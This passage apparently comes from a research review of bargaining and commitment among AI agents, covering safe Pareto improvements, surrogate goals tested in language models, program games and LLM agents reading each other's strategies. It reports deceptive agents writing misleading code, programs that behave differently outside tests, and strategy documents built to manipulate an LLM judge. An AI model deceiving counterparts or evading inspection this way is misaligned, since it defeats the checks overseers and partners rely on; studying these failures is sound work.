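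The parties set up the token game so that each party's payoffs are its original payoffs multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If A's payoffs all double and then rise by 10, for example, whatever was best for A before is still best. The parties should therefore play the token game as they would have played the original. If every outcome is at least as good for both parties as the one it replaces, and some are better, the token game is a safe Pareto improvement.

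No such token game exists when two parties divide 100 points without outside help. The 60–40 and 50–50 divisions already use all the points, so the token game can't improve either one for A without hurting B, and both must stay as they are. Multiplying A's payoffs by a number and adding a constant leaves both 60 and 50 unchanged only if the number is 1 and the constant is 0. A's payoff from a clash therefore can't change either, even if it is −20. A theorem in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper implies that letting A and B pay each other doesn't help.

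The two sides can get around this limit by selling a ticket to an outsider before they bargain. Suppose an impasse would leave both sides with nothing. If their demands clash, the ticket holder gets the 100 points that would have gone unclaimed. The two sides still get nothing from the clash, but they keep the price of the ticket whatever happens.

In the earlier mix of 40% obstinate agents demanding 70 and 60% adaptive ones, 16% of bargains end in an impasse. Preventing these impasses is worth up to 16 points per bargain to a buyer who knows this rate but not which types will meet. If the two sides share the 16 points equally, their average payoff rises from 42 points each to 50.

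The buyer must have no influence over the bargain. The two sides mustn't bind themselves to large demands before the sale, because that would make the ticket more valuable. They also mustn't learn the price until they have finished bargaining, since they could learn something about each other from it. For the buyer, the ticket is an ordinary bet that may lose money.

Many other games leave more room for improvement than the division of 100 points. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. In these games, letting the players pay each other made improvements through token games considerably more common and larger. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, since they can divide the gains in more ways.

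### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten to do something harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

Suppose A threatens to reduce B's points by 20, at a loss of 20 of its own, unless B accepts a 30-point share. B's owner could make B's program treat A destroying 20 of A's own points as equally bad. A can then threaten to do that instead, and B's program is exactly as likely to give in. If it refuses and A carries out the threat, A still loses 20 points, but B's owner loses nothing.

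So far, A has no reason to prefer the new, harmless threat. B's program could provide one by responding to a harmless threat that would reduce A's score by 19.8 points as if it were an ordinary threat that would reduce it by 20. A is then slightly better off making the harmless threat. A must also be able to trust that B's program will respond to it as it would to a real one.

Surrogate goals don't require B's owner to judge whether A is in a strong bargaining position or what division would be fair. They also don't change A's chance of getting its way, whereas a policy of never giving in to threats would hurt A.

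However, it probably matters when B adopts the surrogate goal. If B's owner sets B's demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make threats harmless, B may demand too much. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will treat the threats as real when it sets its demands. DiGiovanni also discusses a gap Oesterheld found in the case for surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal may do better than by default, but it might do better still with some third strategy. Renegotiation avoids part of this difficulty because owners can add it to whatever program they would otherwise have chosen.

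Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one example, a rival tells a business owner to leave the local market or face $100 worth of negative advertising, and in the surrogate version the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead.

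The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain the surrogate goal in the model's instructions. The second was to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples, to respond to a surrogate threat as it had to the ordinary one. The third used the model in three separate steps to check for a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and decide how to respond to the rewritten version. The fourth added fine-tuning to improve the rewriting.

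Because the steps are separate, the model has no information that the threat is harmless when it decides whether to give in. Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than instructions alone. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged whenever it finds no surrogate threat. The other approaches sometimes strongly affected behaviour in unrelated situations.

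These results show that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike, at least when it only has to choose between giving in and refusing. They don't show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is much older than the models now in use.

### Revealing information only to a safe partner

Private information can cause a fight even when both sides would prefer some division to fighting. Suppose A offers B a share of 100 points, and B can accept or fight. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 points, and each side loses 20 points from fighting. B may be weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak B expects a net gain of 0 from fighting and will accept an offer of 1. A strong B expects 50 and will accept 51.

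If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, offering 1 point earns A 72.3 on average, while offering 51 would earn it only 49. A therefore offers 1, and B fights if it is strong. In that fight, A expects 10 points and B expects 50, so both would have preferred to split the points 49–51.

Being able to prove its strength would often be enough for B to avoid incompatible demands. A strong B would provide the proof, and A would conclude that a B that didn't was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which this fails. If B lets inspectors assess its army, they will also learn which of two locations is its weak point.

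Suppose A gains 10 points and B loses 30 if A makes a surprise attack on B's weak point, while A loses 20 if it attacks the wrong location. Without an inspection, A would lose 5 points on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, A would know where to attack and would do so. A strong B that accepted 51 points would then be left with 21, so it prefers to keep the location secret and fight for an expected 50.

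DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side's program decide whether to reveal information after reading the other's commitment. For example, B's program could reveal everything only if A's program is committed to offering 51 points to a strong B and 1 point to a weak B, and to not exploiting B's vulnerability. Otherwise, B's program would reveal nothing and act to limit A's gains.

| | A's average | Strong B | Weak B |
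|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 72.3 | 50 | 1 |
| Conditional disclosure | 84 | 51 | 1 |

A weak B can't get 51 by pretending to be strong, because DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that programs can verify what other programs disclose. Without that assumption, a weak B would always claim to be strong, and this arrangement would fail.

The folk theorem extends to such commitments. The minimum each party must get depends on its own private information, and every efficient outcome that meets these minimums is possible in equilibrium. Programs can come close to these equilibria by simulating each other, so they don't need identical text. An owner could gain only a little by submitting a different program.

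DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems can't make themselves transparent or bind themselves to this extent. Their theorem also doesn't remove the first cause of failure. If both sides know that B is strong, B needs at least 50 points and A at least 10, so B could get anything from 50 to 90. A's program might offer 51 while B's program reveals its information only to a program that offers 80. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that ideas from this work could be used to extend renegotiation to private information, but leave that for later research.

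### Testing whether models would keep the option open

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help. His agenda focuses on early mistakes that could prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. To avoid this, the developer could let the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when no human can be consulted.

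The agenda proposes to test whether current models make this kind of mistake. Some tests would check whether a model makes or recommends commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for them. Others would check whether it suggests an improvement when one would clearly help. Researchers would also examine the model's reasoning:

- whether it can recognise a safe Pareto improvement and describe its properties correctly
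- whether it makes clear errors about the other side's incentives
- whether it is too confident about questions that experts still dispute
- whether it looks for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment

DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations and then test agents that negotiate through subagents. Later tests would use more complex simulations, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. He also wants to test whether models do better when they receive explanatory material.

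He intends to count only clear mistakes, because an agent can have legitimate reasons to refuse a safe Pareto improvement. Trying to change a model's bargaining behaviour more broadly could also have harmful side effects. He thinks clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and he isn't sure how much tests of current models will reveal about later ones.

This programme has produced little evidence so far. In the agenda, DiGiovanni reports informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts, even with substantial background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the group has since posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will unwisely make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. The update gives no scores and attributes the slow progress to very limited staff capacity.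 DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and his rough criteria for a clear mistake. The surrogate-goal experiment tested a different ability, which was carrying out an improvement that someone else had already chosen.

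## How much of an agent must be visible for its commitment to count?

If B commits to demanding 60 of the 100 points, it gains only if A finds out. So far we have mostly assumed that A sees such a commitment perfectly or not at all. But real observers misread things, see only part of an agent, or have to spend resources to look more closely.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses its advantage if there is even a slight chance that the other side will misread its move. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, illustrate this with a small game in which a leader chooses whether to press or hold back. The follower then receives an occasionally wrong signal of that choice and decides whether to yield or resist. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

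| Leader's choice | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Hold back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the signal is always right, the leader presses, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80. If there is no signal, the leader holds back, because holding back gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower then resists, and the leader gets only 3.20.

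If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the game with no signal, in which the leader holds back and the follower resists whatever the signal shows. There is no such equilibrium in which the leader presses, because a follower sure that the leader will press would dismiss any signal to the contrary as an error and yield anyway. The leader would then hold back to earn 6.40.

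In the demand game, if A moves first and B may misread A's demand, A can still end up with a good deal but can no longer choose the division. A 99–1 split remains an equilibrium, with B demanding 1 whatever it reads. Every other division down to 1–99 is an equilibrium too, just as when both sides move at once.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if the players never randomise. Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise has another equilibrium, in which the leader presses 99% of the time. A signal that the leader held back is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower yields about 49% of the time after seeing it. After a signal that the leader pressed, the follower always yields. The leader averages 4.78, almost as much as with a perfect signal. Even with 10% noise, it averages 4.60.

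Turocy (2016) points out in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that Bagwell himself had noticed this kind of equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens went further and argued that rational players should expect it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to games with many players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They found that at least one outcome of the noise-free game survives a little noise, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

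Huck and Müller had students in Berlin play the game for money. Each leader hid a choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the signal on the outside was true. The table shows how many leaders pressed.

| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
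| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders held back at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but they learned to press with experience. Followers mostly trusted the signal, resisting only 16 of the 212 times they read that the leader had pressed. Huck and Müller suspect that leaders with a perfect signal sometimes held back out of boredom. They also thought a game with more than two options per side might produce results between the two predictions.

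Even a small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even slightly to see the action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. A follower that already expects a certain move won't pay to confirm it, and if the follower won't check, the leader has no reason to make that move. The value of commitment returns if the players are not fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that it can also survive in contests where one side moves first and the other can buy a more or less precise view of that move.

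### Seeing some parts and not others

In these models, errors happen by chance. An owner may also be able to choose what the other side sees and hide the part that matters. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) examines what happens when an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question for programs that bargain or cooperate on behalf of their owners.

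In this model, each program receives a belief about the other program rather than its code. The belief gives a probability for each program the other owner might have submitted, and it depends on which one that owner did submit. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the correct program, the two sides are fully transparent, as in Tennenholtz's program game. If the belief is the same whatever the other owner submits, it reveals nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

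Between these extremes, an owner may be able to make its program take any action without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues call this having undetectable deviations. They prove that if both sides have them and nobody randomises, the possible equilibrium outcomes when agents read each other's code are exactly those of the original game.

In any equilibrium, B's program responds to what it sees of A's program, so its response stays the same if A's owner substitutes a lookalike that takes a different action. A's action must therefore already be its best reply to B's, or A's owner would make the substitution. The same holds for B, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If only one side has undetectable deviations, only that side must be playing its best reply.

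This removes the cooperative equilibrium from the Prisoner's Dilemma, because either owner could substitute a lookalike that defects. It also removes the wasteful equilibrium in which two matching programs each demand 30 and leave 40 points unclaimed. A's owner could submit a lookalike that demands 70, and B's program would still demand 30.

In the ultimatum game, the theorem applies to a program that looks firm but would settle for less. B's program displays the rule "reject anything below 60", but B's owner can add a hidden setting that makes it accept any offer above zero. A sees the same rule either way, so A's offer can't depend on the setting. Both versions accept an offer of 60, but if A offers 10, the program gets 10 points with the hidden setting and nothing without it. B's owner never loses by adding the setting, so A has good reason to expect it and offer 1.

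Like B's spoken threat to reject a low offer, the displayed rule can then be part of a Nash equilibrium without being credible.

A single visible line of B's code is enough if A knows that the line blocks every offer below 60. A could read 10,000 lines and still learn nothing useful if one hidden setting overrides them, so the amount of code A can see makes no difference here.

### Eight programs with a blurred view

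The theorem doesn't cover cases where the other side can detect some changes but not others. Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases by computing what happens among eight programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

One program always cooperates and another always defects. Four run their opponent against test programs and decide from the results. For example, the tit-for-tat program cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The remaining two are Prisoner's Dilemma versions of the earlier proof-searching programs. The strict one cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the trusting one defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

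How the strict and trusting programs play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues showed that they must take opposite actions. The proof uses symmetry, since swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the strict program's code produces the trusting one. The strict program cooperates only on proof, so it never cooperates with a defector. It therefore defects, while the trusting program cooperates and loses a point.

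Under full transparency, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each side uses the strict program at least a ninth of the time. In another equilibrium, both sides cooperate about 61% of the time.

To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues used the replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixes of the eight programs, and every mix ended in full cooperation. The strict program survived every time, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat.

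When the exercise was repeated with seven and twelve programs, full cooperation emerged every time. With ten, it emerged 97.5% of the time. The set of ten included a program that cooperates with every program except the strict one, and this helped unconditional defectors compete against the strict program.

The results also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In two of the pairings, the strict program would cooperate only if it could prove, within its length limit, that another search of about the same length must fail. The main results assume that it can't. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

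Duclaux and colleagues model partial visibility by spreading each program's belief over programs similar to its real opponent. They define transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this belief removes on average. Each program also has a level of caution. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity.

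At caution 0.8, no population reached full cooperation at transparency 0.47, and every population did at 0.48. At caution 1, full cooperation required full transparency. These results are based on measuring similarity by how programs behave against the other programs. Duclaux and colleagues also tried measuring it by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The table shows the lowest transparency at which populations reached full cooperation.

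| Caution | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below these levels, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency, all with the behavioural measure, where populations never settled and cooperated about 20% of the time.

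The sudden jump may not occur in other settings. The programs follow an all-or-nothing rule, so a tiny change in belief can switch a program from defecting to cooperating. The jump also depends on the assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps, since better information can also change how the programs act.

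### How sure must a bargainer be?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a bargaining game, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and, in this version, have no shares to argue over. In the demand game, they also disagree about who should give way. Greater transparency could encourage larger demands, because an obstinate type does better when adaptive opponents can recognise it.

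A general measure of similarity can also miss the difference that matters most in a bargain. "Demand 70" and "demand 70, but take 30 if refused" have almost the same text, and they behave alike towards anyone who accepts the demand. B needs to know which of the two it faces, but it would tend to confuse them if it relied on similarity of code or behaviour.

Suppose A's program displays a fixed demand for d of 100 points, where d is above 50, but the demand may be a bluff and A would then settle for 50. B can accept the remaining 100 − d points, or insist on 50 and get nothing if A is firm. B does better to accept only if the probability that A is firm is above (d − 50)/50.

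| A's displayed demand | B gives way if the chance that A is firm is above |
|---|---|
| 55 | 10% |
| 60 | 20% |
| 70 | 40% |
| 90 | 80% |
| 99 | 98% |

The evidence a commitment needs to succeed therefore grows with its demand, from weak evidence for a modest demand to near certainty for a greedy one. Suppose half of all displayed demands are bluffs, and an inspection clears every firm program but catches only nine bluffs in ten. A program that passes is then about 91% likely to be firm, which is enough to support a demand of 95. If nine in ten displays are bluffs, that probability falls to 53%, which supports a demand of at most 76. The more such displays earn, the more owners will want to mimic them, so a successful inspection method can become less informative over time.

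### What can an outsider learn about a neural network?

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. If an owner published its network's weights, the other side could run the network on any offer. But it couldn't read the minimum share the network would accept from the weights, as it could from the line "reject anything below 60", and it might not be able to prove a minimum either.

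Running A's network to predict a particular bargain also has limits. B would need the exact input the network will receive, including its instructions and everything the two sides will have said by then. If the network makes some choices at random, B can learn only how likely each choice is.

Publishing A's weights also exposes its owner, because B could rehearse the bargain thousands of times to find the message that gets the most out of A's network. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar imbalance on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together. The operators who decide the order of transactions can simulate other people's trades and insert their own just before or after them. Sun and colleagues expect some owners to refuse to share their weights, for privacy or commercial reasons.

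Behavioural tests don't require access to the weights. If B's network rejects a low offer in all of 300 independent mock bargains, A can be fairly confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of such offers. But the real bargain may differ from the mock ones. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an owner can change a program's behaviour on every input outside the tests without the tester noticing. Testing works as a deterrent only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real bargain. A detail that appears only in real bargains, such as a valid account number, could be enough for the program to tell them apart.

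Interpretability tools, which look inside a network, could in principle reveal how it would respond to untested inputs. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents reason about each other, although they say much work remains before their theory applies to large networks.

Their theorem suggests a standard for judging these tools. A reading supports a commitment only if it would change whenever the network's behaviour in the real bargain changed. If an owner can train the network to give in without changing the reading, the reading is no more credible than an announcement. A tool that detects only some of these changes can still be useful, since a demand for 60 needs only a 20% chance of being firm to succeed.

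An owner who won't reveal an agent's weights could let a third-party mediator inspect them and report only the verdict. Sun and colleagues warn that the mediator could take bribes to issue false reports, with little risk of being caught because no single agent would have the evidence to expose it. The mediator could also exploit what it learns. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who has seen every bid can add a fake one just below the highest. Similarly, a mediator who knows that A would accept 30 points could sell that information to B.

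Cryptography can replace some of this trust by letting an owner prove that an output came from a network with certain weights, without revealing the weights. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that existing methods could do this for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but added 10 to 20 times the normal running time. Such a proof doesn't establish how the network will answer next time.

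### Binding the deal instead of the agent

A smart contract is a program that many computers run on a blockchain, and no ordinary participant can change it alone. It could enforce a forfeit like the one in Schelling's house sale. For example, B could deposit 40 points, which the contract destroys if B accepts a share below 40. A can read the contract and doesn't need to see inside B's program, as long as A expects B to avoid the loss. Unlike the house buyer's bet, this forfeit involves no third party who could agree to cancel it.

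The contract can respond only to what the ledger records. B could accept 40 points on the ledger, secretly return 30, and keep the deposit despite settling for 10. Sun and colleagues raise the general problem that a commitment can work as written and still fail because its inputs don't match reality.

The penalty also has to exceed what B could gain by breaking the commitment. According to Sun and colleagues, most commitment systems in use in 2023 relied on catching and penalising violations. This works poorly when a rare violation can bring a very large gain, and they mention a $20 million loss from the exploitation of such an imbalance.

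Even with contracts, Sun and colleagues expect agents to race to commit first, since the first to commit can take nearly all the gains. An agent might flood the network with messages so that a mediator never receives its rival's commitment. The rival would then be bound by a commitment that no one else knew about.

### Changes after the inspection

Even a perfect reading of an agent's code shows only what the agent is like when it is inspected. B's owner could show A a network that never accepts less than 60 and then send a different one to bargain. A could detect the replacement with a cryptographic proof, but only if A insists on one before the deal takes effect. B's owner could also ignore the network's answer and sign a different deal personally.

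Further training can change the network itself, as fine-tuning did in the surrogate-goal experiment. B's owner could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly differ after any retraining. A would learn from a mismatch that the weights had changed, but not whether the change affected B's bargaining. Owners often have innocent reasons to update a network, so A can't treat every update as a broken commitment.

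The network can also stay the same while the system around it changes. An AI agent may read documents, keep notes and call other programs. Someone could add an instruction to accept 30, or a tool could pass a stalled negotiation to a second network that concedes more easily. In either case, an inspector who read the first network correctly would still predict the wrong deal.

A can therefore rely on B's commitment only if it covers every route to a different deal, including through B's owner. To enforce a minimum of 60, B's owner could send every deal through a small contract that rejects anything lower. A would need to read the contract and check that no deal, refund or side payment could bypass it. B could still retrain its network as often as it liked. A promise to treat both sides impartially is much harder to enforce this way, because no simple contract can detect every way of breaking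 it.

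## What do language-model agents do when their strategies are open to each other?

Nobody can tell from a language model's weights the lowest share it would accept, but the model can write a short program to bargain on its behalf and show that program to the other side. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran the first experiments on how language models handle such program games. They began by testing whether models can predict what a program will do by reading it.

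The test used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction. Because a class name like "TitForTat" reveals the strategy, they also tested versions with uninformative class names, and versions in which every name was a random string.

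| Share of correct predictions | Original names | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, told to reason step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, told to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

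The best models therefore relied mostly on the logic of the code. They made more mistakes about programs that choose at random.

Large demands could still succeed with an error rate of one in eight. If half of all displayed demands are bluffs, and B's reader classifies 88% of each kind correctly, B does better to give way to any demand below 94 that the reader classifies as firm. But bluffs written to fool a reader would probably be harder to classify than these library programs, whose authors had little reason to hide what the programs did. The test also involved only one very simple opponent, whereas a bargainer needs to know how a program will respond to the bargainer's own program.

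### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid on which coins of two colours appear. A player gains 1 point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

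Each experiment had ten independent runs of ten stages. In every stage, the model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played ten rounds. The model could see the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. When the new program ran, it also received the opponent's current code and could respond to it.

Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped, including through the way they wrote their code. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each program by its purpose.

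Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote programs that seemed mainly intended to mislead. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that listed its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each, and chose the move with the best result. All three types of agent scored highest against cooperative agents, but cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

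The programs examined their opponents' code mainly in the first stage. After that, the model itself did most of the adapting, reading the opponent's last program and writing a new one to counter it. About 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped their code-reading routines in favour of simple rules like tit for tat. Tit for tat works just as well when nobody can read it, so the cooperation in this game may come more from repeated play than from open code.

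Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average scores into the replicator dynamics to find out which instructions would spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Selection among proof-searching programs had favoured cooperation far more consistently. The two results aren't directly comparable, because selection in the language-model study acted on three ways of instructing the same model, and the model could rewrite its program at every stage.

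Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they studied only two games with two players, assumed perfect transparency, and used a model whose training data probably included descriptions of such strategies.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, gave a similar task to agents with no conflict of interest, using three small games in which both agents always received the same payoff. The model o4-mini wrote a program for one agent in response to the other agent's program, then revised it using error messages and scores from trial games. The agents then swapped roles. In the hardest game, each agent got 11 if both chose the first of three actions, but each lost 30 if one of them chose the second. The programs reached the best outcome in all three games almost immediately.

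The agents did less well at gathering food on a grid, where both had to pick up each item together. Scores varied widely and fell late in the run, so the method kept the best pair of programs it had found, which came from the sixteenth revision. Lin and colleagues describe these results as not yet stable. The games show that a model can read a partner's code well enough to coordinate with it, at least in simple cases, but they don't show what the model would do if the partner wanted a larger share.

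### Agents that must agree before anything binds

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are not language models and that learn by trial and error. Each agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing the other's proposal, each decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If both commit, they must carry it out; otherwise, each can act as it likes.

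In ten training runs on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. They also learned to refuse when the other agent proposed defection, and to defect whenever there was no binding plan. Agents that learned independently without commitments ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments under a contract.

The training method gave these agents some help by letting each calculate how changing its own proposal would affect the other's willingness to commit. Agents had direct access to each other's decision rules in one version and had to estimate them in another. Both versions reached cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though the second fluctuated more on the way. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant that builds in some concern for mutual benefit by penalising agents in training for proposing plans that would leave anyone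 worse off than having no plan.

One of their games comes closer to bargaining. In each round, one player can gain 2 while the other loses 1, or both can get nothing. No plan for a single round benefits both, so the researchers let the agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. One agent could instead have gained in two thirds of the rounds, averaging 1 while the other averaged 0, which is no worse for the other than having no plan. They settled on equal turns, perhaps because both learned in the same way.

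Under these rules, no commitment binds until both agents consent, so neither can gain by committing early, and they have no reason to enter a commitment race. But A and B could still disagree about whether to commit to 60–40 or 50–50, and if either refused, they would still be in the original demand game.

### Strategies written in ordinary language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game in which one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally or takes them all, and the other player has no move. Each player's strategy is a short document, rather than code, that describes how that player would act as dictator. The dictator's decision can depend on what the other player's document says.

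Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the strategies. For each decision, it received the rules and both documents, applied the dictator's strategy to the recipient's, and answered "share" or "take". Each of nine strategies played dictator once against every strategy, including a copy of itself, for 81 decisions in total. The table shows six of them.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
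| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient cooperates and wouldn't share with defectors | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient's strategy shows a norm of returning cooperation | 56.30 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

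Conditional strategies took the top seven places. The order of the first two means little, because changing any one of the judge's decisions would move at least one score by far more than the gap between them. The broader ranking is more secure, because GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as the first judge in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. All the disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as sharing with defectors.

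Glass also modelled strong selection in favour of higher-scoring strategies. About 80% of random starting mixes led to a population divided equally between Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator. The rest led to a mixture in which Mirror and Chivalry were the most common strategies and Generous survived. Selfish almost disappeared in both cases.

When two Mirrors meet, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their documents. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for proof-searching programs, but nothing in the two documents determines it here. The judge chose sharing, which Glass describes as "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A more suspicious judge could read the same documents and have both dictators take everything.

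The success of conditional sharing also depends on how units translate into payoffs. Glass assumed that each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so giving up 30 of the 60 units lowers the dictator's payoff by only about a fifth of what the recipient gains. If players cared only about their number of units, as A and B do, sharing would create no surplus. In Glass's analysis of that case, Selfish makes up a quarter of the population, the same share as Mirror, the coalition and Chivalry.

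Written strategies also allow a kind of cheating that code does not. In the comments on an earlier call for entries, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a reader objected that the most successful documents would be those that manipulate the judge, whatever the opponent's document said. The reply was that a person reviews the entries and rejects clear attempts at manipulation. Two bargaining agents would have no such reviewer unless they agreed on one. The reader also suggested using programs instead, but the reply was that this would be unworkable because each program would have to analyse another complex enough to analyse it in return.

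The language models in these tournaments only interpreted strategies that somebody else had supplied, so they had nothing to gain. Glass reports that Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning defected more readily when they played one-shot games themselves. He suggests that the same models might cooperate conditionally if they could read each other's strategies, but his tournaments didn't test this. Players in his game also couldn't demand 60% or reject an offer, so the results concern when to share and provide little evidence about how much to ask for.

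### Contracts in code and contracts in words

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models bargain over contract terms. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Red starts with red chips, Blue starts with blue chips, and each also gets two green chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

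On 20 of the 80 boards, either player could finish alone; on another 20, neither could; and on the remaining 40, only Red could. Six models (GPT-4.1, Haiku-4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models) each played against a copy of themselves, with instructions to be selfish. GPT-4.1 played each board five times under each type of contract, and the others once.

Without a contract, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but could break the promise when the time came. They broke 32% of such promises on average, from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers then let players negotiate one of three contracts before the first move:

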